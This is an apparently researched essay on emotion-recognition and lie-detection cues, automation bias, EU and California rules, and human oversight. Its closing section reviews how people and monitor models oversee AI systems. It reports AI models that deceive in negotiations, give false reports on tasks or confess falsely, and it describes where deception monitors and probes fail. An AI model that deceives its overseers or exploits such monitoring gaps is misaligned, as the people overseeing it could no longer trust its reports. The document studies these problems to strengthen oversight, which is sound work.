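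Patents are even weaker evidence of what workplaces use. *Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace* (Boyd and Andalibi, 2023) analysed 86 patent applications for systems that read workers' emotions. An application shows what an inventor hopes to protect, and many inventions never become products. Sales forecasts are also a poor measure of workplace use. The Atlantic cites an estimate that the market for emotion AI will triple to $9 billion by 2030, but that figure would include research tools and advertising tests as well as systems that supervisors use.

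### What workers report

Nazanin Andalibi of the University of Michigan and her colleagues have done much of the research on people whose employers might use software to read their emotions. For *Emotion AI at Work* (2023), Roemmich, Schaub and Andalibi interviewed 15 US workers, who saw such software as a serious invasion of privacy. The workers also expected it to enforce emotional labour, the effort of showing the feelings a job requires. Some said they would fake the right emotions to keep their real ones private.

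*Data Subjects' Perspectives on Emotion Artificial Intelligence Use in the Workplace* (Corvite, Roemmich and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger survey of 395 US adults, with extra participants from groups the researchers thought were more exposed to harm. About a third saw no benefit to themselves. Half raised privacy concerns, and 36% worried that employers would accept wrong readings without question.

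That last worry is about automation bias in supervisors, which a survey of workers can't detect. Many of the participants had also never worked under the software and had to imagine it. People might find it less intrusive once they are used to it, or more intrusive if they lose a bonus because of it.

Some of the worry about wrong readings is justified. *"I Didn't Know I Looked Angry"* (Kaur, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) compared facial-emotion software's readings with what 15 employees of a technology company said they felt during a working day. The two agreed at most 59% of the time, even when the researchers took the work context into account. The errors may also affect some groups more than others. The Atlantic feature describes a study by Rhue in which emotion software rated Black basketball players as angrier than their white teammates, sometimes even when they were smiling. A supervisor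 who ranked agents by their number of "angry" flags would pass on such a bias without noticing.

### The missing evidence on judges

There seems to be no published field experiment in which supervisors see emotion readings for some agents but not others, and their judgments are then compared with what the agents said they felt. There seems to be no similar experiment with recruiters either. The human-resources professionals in the Taiwanese interview study never saw the software's estimates, so their ratings can't show how seeing a score would affect a recruiter's judgment.

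The existing evidence is about cruder measures than emotion scores. The Decoder mentions a 2022 New York Times investigation which found that the insurer UnitedHealth had marked down social workers for not typing while they were talking to patients. A manager could have seen the problem by asking what the social workers were doing. A reading of "low empathy" is harder to check, which suggests that similar mistakes with emotion scores could last longer. But managers may be more sceptical of a machine that claims to detect feelings than of one that tracks typing.

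The strongest field study of agents, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI that suggested replies in text chats rather than labeling customers' emotions. Agents resolved about 15% more problems per hour, and customers became more polite. Agents can judge a suggested reply by reading it, and they soon see whether it solves the problem. They can't check an emotion label in either way, so the study gives reason to expect that AI can help agents, but not that emotion labels will.

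### When people perform for the software

People may change how they behave when they know that software is reading them. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) tested this in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, which reports 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who believed an AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical, and as less intuitive and emotional, than people who expected a human assessor. The researchers traced this to a belief that AI values analytical qualities. Prompting participants to question that belief reduced the effect.

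If everyone made the same adjustment, the ranking would change little. Suppose a recruiter rates applicants from 0 to 10 on how analytical they seem, and Ana would normally get 7 and Ben 6. If each gains one point by acting more analytical for the AI, Ana still comes first. But if Ben has read advice about AI interviews and gains three points while Ana gains none, he leads by 9 to 7, and the ratings partly reflect who prepared for the software.

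Human review doesn't easily undo this, because the AI has already changed the evidence that the reviewer sees. A recruiter who ignores the AI's score and watches the recording still sees the interview that Ben gave for the AI. If the job is nursing, Ben may have hidden the warmth that would have won over a human interviewer.

An agent's voice could also become a less reliable sign of how the agent feels. Cushing worries about having to do "the work of making the emotion robot think that I'm sufficiently cheerful". Agents already do similar work for customers and bosses, so the software would add to an existing demand. Supervisors can sometimes hear the strain in a forced voice, but an agent who learns which tone scores well may repeat it on every call. The dashboard would then show improvement even if the agent was exhausted, and the supervisor might no longer hear the strain.

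### Scores that make themselves come true

When people learn how an algorithm has scored them, their behaviour can also move towards the score, even when the score is wrong. Bauer and Gill (2024) found this in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, and their results fit two explanations. One is anchoring, in which people use the score as a starting point for how to behave. The other is "moral wiggle room", in which someone scored as selfish may feel freer to act selfishly because others already expect it. Part of the effect appeared only when the score came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

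A bad score can look accurate if learning it makes people behave as it predicted. Suppose a company's software picks 50 of 100 agents at random, labels them "impatient", and tells them so. Without the labels, 20% of both the labelled and unlabelled agents would have sounded impatient the next month. If learning the label raises that to 30%, 15 of the labelled agents will sound impatient, compared with 10 of the others. A manager would conclude that the software had identified the more impatient agents, although it chose them at random.

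The company could detect this by hiding the labels from a random half of the agents. It would also have to hide them from those agents' supervisors, because a supervisor who expects impatience from an agent may provoke it. The random labels would then predict nothing about that half.

Bauer and Gill's result doesn't mean that people always move towards their scores. An agent who learns that they sound impatient may try to sound patient, which is what coaching software is meant to achieve. Which way an agent reacts probably depends on what they gain by changing and whether they think they can. The study's participants weren't call-centre workers receiving emotion scores, so the size of the effect at work is unknown. People need to know their scores to dispute them, but the finding suggests that knowing may also change how they behave, which complicates the case for openness.

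### iBorderCtrl

At a border, travellers have even less power to object. The EU-funded iBorderCtrl project ran from 2016 to 2019 with a budget of about €4.5 million and held pilots in Hungary, Greece and Latvia. The European Commission described the design in *Smart lie-detection system to tighten EU's busy borders* (2018). Travellers would register at home, upload their documents and answer an animated border guard's questions through a webcam, while software looked for signs of lying in their faces. A border official would then see the results on a handheld device. Travellers with low risk scores would get a short check, and the rest a more detailed one.

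The system included document checks and face matching as well as the lie detector. The guard would still decide, but the score would determine how closely they looked at each traveller. This can distort the record much as the doctors' sensitivity labels did. Guards who search high-risk travellers more thoroughly will find more contraband among them, even if the lie detector doesn't work.

In the developers' published test, 32 volunteers acted out truthful and deceptive roles, so they didn't face the stakes of a real crossing. There seems to be no published comparison of guards' decisions with and without the score. The pilots therefore don't show whether guards would have followed a lie flag, ignored it or used it only for travellers they already suspected.

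In 2019, Ryan Gallagher and Ludovica Jona of The Intercept published *We Tested Europe's New Lie Detector for Travelers — and Immediately Triggered a False Positive*. Jona took the lie detector test at the border between Serbia and Hungary and answered 16 questions honestly. The system classified four of her answers as false. A police officer said the result called for further checks, though nobody carried them out. Jona learned her result only after formally requesting her data. A single test can't establish an error rate, but it shows how hard it could be for travellers to contest a result they never see.

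In *The politics of deceptive borders*, Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2020) argued that the theory behind the project's lie detector was unproven and that, because so few travellers lie, most of the people flagged by even a much better system would be honest. The project's defenders could reply that it was research with volunteers, and that testing an idea is how to find out whether it works. That reply would be more convincing if outsiders could see all the results.

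Patrick Breyer, then a German member of the European Parliament, sued for access to the project's documents. In 2021, the EU's General Court ruled that the agency funding the project should have considered releasing more of some documents, but let it withhold much of the rest to protect the developers' commercial interests. The Court of Justice rejected Breyer's appeal in 2023.

### What the EU bans

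The EU's AI Act has banned using AI to infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban concerns biometric data, such as a face, a voice or the rhythm of someone's typing. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) therefore exclude software that judges mood only from the words in a message. They count job applicants as part of the workplace, so an employer can't use AI to read an applicant's emotions from an interview video. The guidelines aren't binding, and the courts will have the final say.

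The ban does not cover customers. One of the guidelines' examples is a call centre that tracks customers' anger or impatience by voice to help its employees cope. Software in the EU can therefore legally label a customer "angry" on the agent's screen, but it cannot label the agent "angry" for a supervisor. A company whose software analyses both voices on a call would have to ensure that the software does not infer the agent's emotions.

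The safety exception doesn't cover general monitoring of stress or burnout, which the guidelines don't accept as a safety purpose. Detecting tiredness needs no exception, because the Act treats fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. An employer in the EU can therefore use a camera to detect whether a driver is drowsy, but needs a real medical or safety reason to detect whether the driver is angry.

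The Act is less strict about borders. It classes "polygraphs and similar tools" used in migration and border control as high-risk, which brings extra duties but no ban. A successor to iBorderCtrl could therefore be legal in the EU, even though an employer would break the law by using the same software to read staff's emotions.

The Decoder reports that MorphCast responded to the ban by moving its headquarters from Florence to the San Francisco Bay Area. The company still can't sell emotion monitoring to EU employers, because the Act also covers foreign companies that supply the EU market. California passed its own ban shortly after the move.

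### What California bans

California's AB 1883 is now law. The governor approved it on 30 September, according to the official text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) lists it among four bills he signed that day. Santiago's *California moves to bar AI emotion-reading tools at work* (2026) reported on 2 October that he had yet to sign it. The text gives no start date, but most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year, and a law firm's briefing, Barnes & Thornburg's *California passes AB 1883 targeting AI workplace surveillance* (2026), gives 1 January 2027.

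The law forbids employers to use AI surveillance tools on employees to recognise, infer or predict "an individual's emotional state", or to collect neural data (measurements of the nervous system). It covers tools that collect employees' communications, so it appears to apply to software that judges an agent's mood from chat messages. This makes it broader than the ban described in ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), which mentions only predicting emotions from biometric data.

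In other ways, it is narrower than the EU ban. An April draft protected "workers", including independent contractors, but business groups objected. The final version protects employees, defined as people an employer employs, which seems to leave out contractors and job applicants.

| Use | EU | California, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Reading an agent's mood from their voice | Banned | Banned |
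| Reading an agent's mood from chat messages | Outside the ban | Apparently banned |
| Reading a customer's mood from their voice | Outside the ban | Unclear if the tool also records the agent |
| Reading an applicant's mood from a video interview | Banned | Apparently outside the ban |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue with a camera | Outside the ban | Probably outside the ban |
| Detecting a driver's fatigue from brain waves | Outside the ban | Depends on the safety clause |

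It is unclear whether the law covers a tool that displays a customer's mood. The law refers to "an individual's emotional state", so the individual needn't be an employee, but the employer must be using the tool "on employees". An employer could argue that it uses the tool on customers, and a prosecutor could reply that the same tool records and monitors the agent. The employer's reading seems more natural for a law about workplace surveillance, but no court has ruled on it.

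The safety clause is worded just as awkwardly. It allows a tool "to ensure safety, or otherwise if it does not meet the specifications" of the ban. Santiago reads this as letting employers keep using AI surveillance for safety. Barnes & Thornburg reads it as allowing safety tools only if they neither infer emotions nor collect neural data. The April draft clearly supported the second reading, but the legislature later changed the wording. The choice between these readings could decide whether employers may use SmartCap, a headband that measures brain waves to keep truck drivers awake, because it is plainly a safety tool that collects neural data.

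Business groups had warned the Assembly committee about cases like this. They wanted to keep tools that detect shouting or calls for help, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Some of these tools don't need to infer emotion. Software can detect shouting from the loudness of a voice and leave a person to find out whether the speaker is angry, frightened or trying to be heard over a machine. Burger King's count of "thank you" probably falls outside the ban for the same reason, but a friendliness score based on tone of voice might not.

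Enforcement may also be weaker than the ban. An earlier version of the bill, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026), would have let employees sue. The final version relies on the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors, although one clause still mentions penalties that an employee may recover. The maximum penalty is $500 per violation, and Barnes & Thornburg points out that the total depends on what counts as a violation. A call centre that illegally read the moods of 200 agents would owe at most $100,000 if each agent counted as one violation. If each call counted as one and every agent took 40 calls a day, it could owe up to $4 million for a single day.

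## Which safeguards keep a person's own judgment at work?

The bans in the EU and California leave many machine cues legal, including a label that marks a customer as "angry" for an EU call-centre agent. The usual safeguard is to keep a "human in the loop", meaning that a person sees the machine's answer and makes the final decision. Johannes Walter, a researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, says that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". The doctors, recruiters and lie-detection judges in the experiments all made the final decision, but they often copied the machine's mistakes or overruled its right answers.

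Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to estimate whether prison inmates will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) cites reports that officials disagree with the system only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the inmates it rated high-risk went on to reoffend. The 3.2% doesn't prove that officials follow the system blindly, because it covers all inmates and most of the low-risk ratings may be right. But officials don't see the 18% figure when they use the system, and disagreeing takes more work than agreeing because a colleague must validate any changed rating.

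A person in the loop helps only if they know something the machine doesn't, and have the time and a reason to use it.

### Judging before seeing the cue

An agent who notes "in a hurry" before the label appears forms an opinion that the label can't have influenced. Agudo and colleagues tested this approach by asking 150 people in Spain to read witness statements about three defendants and rate each defendant's probability of guilt as high, medium or low. A fictitious AI also rated each defendant. Its ratings fitted the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. One group judged each defendant before seeing the AI's rating. The other group first confirmed or changed the AI's rating, then gave a final judgment with that rating no longer on the screen.

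| Share of people who were right | Judged first | Saw the AI's rating first |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, its rating off the screen | 66% | 37% |
| AI right in two cases, its rating off the screen (right in both) | 35% | 63% |
| AI wrong, its rating on the screen | 43% | 34% |

Seeing a wrong rating first did a lot of harm, but seeing right ratings first helped about as much. Judging first lost most of its benefit once people saw the wrong rating. Their accuracy fell from 66% to 43%, and the difference between that and the other group's 34% could be due to chance. Of the 42 people who judged first and ended up wrong, 32 chose "medium" and only ten gave the AI's rating. The wrong rating seems to have led people to doubt a good judgment more often than to accept the AI's.

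A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, used clearer evidence. When the witnesses pointed to innocence and the AI to guilt, people who judged before seeing the AI's rating put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for people who saw the rating first. Correct ratings made no reliable difference this time, probably because the evidence was clear enough without them. But once both groups had seen the AI's ratings, only about 30% of each were right in all three cases where the AI was wrong.

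Agudo and colleagues also describe a more encouraging experiment by Green and Chen, in which people estimated the chance that defendants would miss a court date or be arrested before trial. People who made their own estimate, saw an algorithm's estimate and then revised theirs were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. Green and Chen's participants could revise their answers by a few points on a 100-point scale, while Agudo's had only three options once they saw the AI's rating, so those in doubt may have chosen "medium".

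A company that asks agents to judge first should keep that judgment on record and not treat it as a draft. Agudo and colleagues suggest letting the person decide, using the AI for a second opinion, and sending disagreements to someone else. This takes a second reviewer's time, so it would suit a recruiter or a fraud investigator better than an agent in the middle of a call, who could perhaps record a judgment with one key but couldn't wait for a colleague.

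### Cues on request and enforced pauses

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They showed 199 online workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. Some workers had no AI. Others saw a simulated AI's suggestions with an explanation, and some of these also saw the AI's confidence figure when it was low. The remaining workers used one of three "cognitive forcing" designs, which interrupt quick decisions. These workers had to click a button to see the suggestion, choose for themselves before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

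The forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with the ordinary ones, but people still followed some wrong suggestions on meals where they would have done better alone. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking gained the most, so a company's pauses might do least for the agents who most need them.

Thinking harder about a plate of food usually helps someone work out which ingredient is the problem, but it may not help them judge whether a stranger is lying, because the statement may contain no good sign either way. A pause seems more promising for judging emotions, since a customer service agent might use it to consider what the customer actually said. A 30-second wait is impractical on a live call, though a supervisor reviewing a recording could easily manage one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for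 Execution Plans* (2026), which applies the idea to AI-assisted writing, warns that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and make their work worse.

The argument for showing a cue only on request is that people may resist advice they didn't ask for. In lie detection, this resistance could make a request button a drawback, because judges who asked for a lie detector's verdict followed its accusations twice as often as judges who were shown them without asking. The button would therefore protect most agents' judgment but give the cue to those most likely to defer to it.

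### Error rates and explanations

Telling people how often a machine is wrong should help them decide how much weight to give it. In the study by Loconte and colleagues, lie-detection judges did give more weight to the more accurate model. But the experiment probably overstates how well error rates would work on the job, because the researchers excluded people who couldn't pick out the model's accuracy from six options after the task. They excluded 52 of the 427 people who had passed an earlier attention check for this reason.

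Overall figures also don't show people which labels to discount, as Rhue's fairness experiment suggested. A confidence figure for each label is more specific, but a low figure can lead people to reject good advice. The most useful figure for the agent would be the share of callers labelled "angry" who later said they had been angry. To calculate it, the company would have to ask those callers whether they had been angry.

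Buçinca and colleagues argue that people rarely examine the explanations meant to help them spot an AI's faulty reasoning, and instead take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) describes five studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues that suggest when explanations do help. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations were easier to understand, and they engaged with explanations more when they could earn more by performing well.

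Those studies used mazes, where anyone can check a proposed route by following it. An emotion label is harder to check. "Angry, because the pitch of the voice rose" is easy to understand, but the customer may just be talking over traffic. "Angry, because she said this is her third call" would be more useful, because the agent can confirm the reason and act on it.

### Accountability and practice with wrong advice

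Having to justify their decisions gives agents a reason to look beyond the label. In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that people on a simulated flight task made fewer automation errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These people could check other instruments, but an agent judging a customer's mood has none to check.

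Accountability can also distort judgment if it covers only one kind of mistake. An agent who is accountable only for missed fraud has a reason to follow every "lie" flag, while one who is accountable only for false accusations has a reason to ignore them all. Accountability can also be unfair, because people already tend to hold an employee more responsible for a mistake when the employee's partner was an AI.

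Training that includes deliberately wrong advice gives people experience catching a machine's mistakes. Elin Bahner and colleagues tried this in 2008 with 24 people who used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial plant. Those whose training included some wrong diagnoses checked the aid's later advice more thoroughly. The study was small, and checking is more useful in a plant, where people can consult gauges, than on a phone call.

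Learners probably need someone to tell them when the advice was wrong, since early errors in the emissions experiment had no clear effect on people who got no feedback. General training may not be enough, because the doctors misled by ChatGPT had all taken a course in using AI critically. Buçinca and colleagues cite medical research in which interventions during a decision improved diagnosis more than teaching people about their biases beforehand.

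A call centre that uses customers' own reports to train agents could mix in some wrong labels. But if half the training labels are wrong and only a tenth of those on real calls are, agents may learn to reject labels they should accept.

### Describing what the customer did

The screen could show "speaking louder than at the start of the call" instead of "angry". The agent can check that by listening, and has to work out what it means, since the customer may be angry, on a bad line or hard of hearing. Software is also more likely to be right about loudness than about anger, because loudness is a property of the sound.

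This idea is promising but unproven, because no published experiment seems to have compared the two kinds of cue in judgments of people. An agent who reads "speaking louder" may think "angry" anyway, and a system that reports only loudness draws attention away from customers who go quiet when they are upset. The agent also has to do more interpreting, and sparing them that work may have been the reason for buying the software.

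A description might teach agents what to listen for, unlike an emotion label, which teaches them only to read the screen. Researchers could test this by randomly showing agents the label, the description or nothing, then giving them all new calls without any cue.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The Act counts emotion recognition as high-risk where it doesn't ban it, so the label on the agent's screen would normally fall under this rule, as would a lie detector at a border. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider (usually the developer) must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

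- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or other biometric data, the Act requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. Police and border authorities may be exempt. Article 14 has no such requirement for emotion labels or lie flags, so one agent or guard can act on them without a second person's confirmation.

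These duties don't apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include emotion recognition. Data Protection Report (2026) adds that AI built into regulated products has until 2 August 2028, and that the delay gives the EU's standards bodies time to explain how companies can comply. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of the AI they use.

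Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the Act's rule on awareness of automation bias can be readily enforced. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider might try to satisfy the rule with a notice saying that automation bias exists. The provider also doesn't control many of the causes. The call centre decides how many calls an agent takes and how much training they get. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that rule doesn't mention automation bias.

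Even if the law required less bias and not just awareness of it, a violation would be hard to prove. One wrong decision can't show that an agent relied too heavily on a label, because people also make mistakes without one. Proof would require many decisions and a way to tell which were right. Laux and Ruschemeier give a hiring example in which a provider treats a system as unfair if it selects women at less than 80% of the rate for men. If a company invites four of ten men and three of ten women to interview, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the system fails the test. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, so the overseer might reasonably see no unfairness.

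The Act also mentions only automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's advice, and not the opposite mistake of relying on it too little. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias could make people reject good advice, and that the resulting mistakes could harm the people being judged. The judges who made an accurate lie detector's results worse relied on it too little, so reminding them about automation bias might have made their judgments even worse.

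Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the coming standards should refer to current research, and that the "gold standard" might be to test each oversight arrangement experimentally, though they expect few to accept the cost. A cheaper test seems possible, in which a company gives agents recorded calls with known answers, attaches right labels to some and wrong labels to others, and counts how often agents accept each kind. This would measure how often agents accept wrong labels and reject right ones, without putting a real customer at risk.

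Having a person make the final decision may not satisfy EU law. In a case about the credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can itself count as an automated decision under data-protection law if the final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could follow the AI Act's oversight rules and still make automated decisions in this sense.

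### California's human-review law

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker based solely on an automated system's output, such as a score. No other US state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). Xinhua reports that the governor signed the act on 30 September 2026, the same day as the ban on emotion surveillance.

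An employer may still rely "primarily" on the system if a person corroborates its output. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) explains that this person can use the data behind the output or other evidence, such as the employee's work, personnel file or peer reviews. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer can't use it to discipline or dismiss the employee. The employer must also tell the employee that it relied on the system and, if the employee asks, describe the data it used about them. The rules start on 1 July 2027, and the penalty for a violation is $500.

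The requirement to find supporting evidence is a stronger safeguard than a duty to be aware of bias, because an outsider can check whether the evidence exists. But the reviewer still starts from the machine's conclusion and then looks for support, the order that did the most harm in Agudo's experiment when the AI was wrong. Suppose a system rates an agent's service as poor, and a manager checks the agent's file for supporting evidence. Almost any file contains a complaint or two, and a manager who has already seen the rating may give them too much weight.

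An earlier version of the bill, summarised in a California Legislature analysis, would have required the reviewer to conduct "an independent investigation". Later summaries mention only corroboration, and allow the reviewer to use the system's own data. If that data is misleading, rechecking it may not reveal the problem. An employer could reduce this risk by asking a manager who hasn't seen the rating to assess a sample of the agent's calls, then comparing that assessment with the rating. An employer might try to avoid the duty by arguing that the score was only one factor among several, and whether that succeeds could depend on how courts interpret "primarily".

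### When to withhold the cue

Every safeguard so far lets the judge see the cue at some point, but it may be better not to show a poor cue at all. Suppose an agent takes 100 calls and judges whether each customer is annoyed. The agent feels sure about 60 of the calls and is right on 54 of those. On the other 40, the agent is right on 22. The table compares two programs that are equally accurate on both kinds of call.

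| Calls judged correctly | Software right 65% of the time | Software right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Agent ignores the label | 76 | 76 |
| Agent follows it only when unsure | 80 | 90 |
| Agent always follows it | 65 | 90 |

With the weaker program, an agent who uses the label perfectly gains four calls, and one who always follows it loses 11. Even the four-call gain is optimistic, because the software is probably less accurate on the calls that puzzle the agent. If it is right about only 55% of them, the agent gains nothing. Once the label has influenced what they hear, the agent may also find it hard to know when they would have been unsure.

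With the stronger program, hiding the label leads to 14 fewer correct judgments. This is the argument against withholding labels, and it could apply to lie detection, where people have little skill to protect. Loconte and colleagues cite a study of interview transcripts in which algorithms were right 69–77% of the time, compared with 55% for lay judges and 59% for experts. They also found that judges rejected good advice partly because they overestimated their own ability to spot lies. Keeping such a tool from judges would preserve their independence but harm the people they misjudge.

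However, Loconte and colleagues add that such systems are 60% to 90% accurate and don't carry over well to new subjects. An insurer would need to test a detector on its own claims, at the rate of fraud it faces, before concluding that the detector does better than its staff. If it does, the insurer could ask for a receipt when the detector flags a claim, and base its decision on the receipt. That would still burden honest customers, because a detector like the one in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment would flag almost half of them, who would then have to look for receipts.

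Improving the cue is worthwhile if better information exists, such as customers' own reports or the history of a complaint. If the software has only the sound of a voice, and the voice doesn't reveal how the customer feels, a better display won't help. A company could find out which situation it is in by hiding the software's emotion labels from a random half of its agents for a month and asking customers how they felt. If the agents without labels read customers just as well, the company should remove the labels from everyone's screens.

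## What does this mean for people who monitor AI systems?

Suppose the call centre has an AI assistant handle its refunds and asks the agent to oversee it. The assistant writes "refund sent" after each case, and a second AI system, the monitor, shows a suspicion score beside the message. The agent is now the judge, the assistant is the target and the score is a machine cue.

Monitors like this are already common. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes language models that review another AI's actions, its written reasoning or both. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can trigger either an automatic safeguard or a review by a person, and many of the techniques are new and poorly understood. The experiments on emotion labels and lie flags apply to a person reviewing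 an AI only by analogy, because the participants were judging other people. Experiments in which people check an AI's work are more direct evidence.

### Alerts, written reasoning and internal readings

The simplest cue is an alert from a model that has read the assistant's messages. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), one model negotiated as a seller while a second monitored its reasoning and raised an alert if it found deception. The researchers audited 60 alerts and judged 50 valid, but they didn't measure how much deception the monitor missed, so its counts are hard to interpret. It flagged 179 deceptions by a small model and 83 by a much larger one. The larger model may have been more honest, or its deception may have been harder to detect.

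Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an overseer can read this text or a summary of it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argued that overseers can use it to look for an intention to misbehave, but that the method is imperfect and may be fragile. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) supports that warning. When AISI tested new models before release, several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, so visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable cue.

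Telling a model to be more open can produce false confessions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that models told to mention any hints in a question did so every time there was one, but also reported hints in 150 of 220 trials that had none. If both rates hold, such a report multiplies the odds that there was a hint by only about 1.5, less than the 1.7 for a flag from von Schenk and colleagues' lie detector.

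A third kind of cue comes from a model's internal state. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word, or part of a word, as a long list of numbers. Researchers collect these lists for honest and dishonest text and fit a weight to each number. The result, called a probe, gives new text a score:

Score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b

The h's are the model's internal numbers, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means the internal state resembles those from the dishonest examples.

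Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, trained probes to detect false reports by AI systems doing everyday tasks, such as returning goods or clearing an inbox. They ran each transcript through a separate open model and scored that model's internal state, so the probes never looked inside the AI that had done the task. The probe for outright false claims had an AUC of 0.979, which sounds nearly perfect. But an overseer has to choose a threshold, and the results depended heavily on that choice:

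| False alarms allowed, as a share of ordinary turns | Runs with a false claim that the probe caught |
|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 (19%) |
| 2% | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| 5% | 37 of 37 (100%) |

A turn is one step in a run, and the average run had 16 turns. Another AI supplied the "false claim" labels, so the probe learned to predict that AI's judgments, much as emotion software learns to predict what onlookers would say.

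Probes can also react to something other than lying, just as a lie detector used on people can react to nervousness. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) gave a model sums to answer in a required format, such as square brackets. For 7 + 6, it compared the true answer "(13)", which broke the format rule, with the false answer "[11]", which followed it. All but one of the existing probes scored below chance, with AUCs between 0.03 and 0.39, because they reacted more to disobedience than to falsehood.

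The researchers also had models play characters, such as a flat-earther, who deny basic facts. Most existing probes seemed to separate these false answers from the models' ordinary true ones, with AUCs of 0.86 to 0.94. But the instruction to play a character appeared only with the false answers, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers put true and false answers under the same instruction, one probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33.

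Their own probe, which they trained partly on true answers that broke an instruction, scored about 0.98 either way, so better training examples evidently help. But one older probe that passed every test for misleading signals on a newer model still scored 0.17 on the characters, so there are probably other misleading signals to find. It's debatable whether a model lies when it plays a flat-earther on request. Von Klinski and colleagues count it as lying because the false answer could mislead a user whatever the model's reason for giving it.

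### People checking an AI's work

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) proposes giving people AI-written critiques of AI output, but warns that people might always defer to a persuasive explanation. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested what kind of help works. They used 1,918 sentences from an AI's replies to users, and careful human raters had already established which were accurate.

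An AI fact-checker searched the web for each sentence, chose quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times, took the most common verdict, and used the share of attempts that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of people.

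The researchers then gave different groups of people different parts of the fact-checker's output. The table shows how each group did on the 280 difficult sentences.

| What people saw | Right when the fact-checker was right | Right when it was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% | 69.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help | No reliable gain |

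Verdicts with reasoning helped people most when the fact-checker was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. Quotations also helped when it was right, but did no detectable harm when it was wrong. This is the closest thing to a test of replacing "angry" with "speaking louder than at the start of the call", because the quotations left people to interpret the evidence and draw their own conclusions.

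The evidence that quotations help is fairly weak, though. The researchers compared nine kinds of help with no help. Even if none of them worked, a result this strong would turn up about one time in five, assuming the tests were independent. In a later round, people had more practice and were right 82.7% of the time without help across all the sentences. Quotations no longer made a reliable difference, and the fullest display, which showed reasoning, verdicts and confidence, made people significantly less accurate. An experienced overseer might therefore do better without the monitor's opinion.

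Choosing which cases people saw also helped. When the researchers accepted the fact-checker's confident verdicts and sent people only the 280 difficult sentences, overall accuracy rose from 87.7% to 89.3%, or about 30 more sentences judged correctly. It reached 91.3% when people had the quotations, although some of that gain may have come from practice.

This division of labour worked because people, who could look things up, judged the difficult sentences better than the fact-checker did. It might not work for lie detection, since the judges in Loconte and colleagues' study made an accurate detector's results worse.

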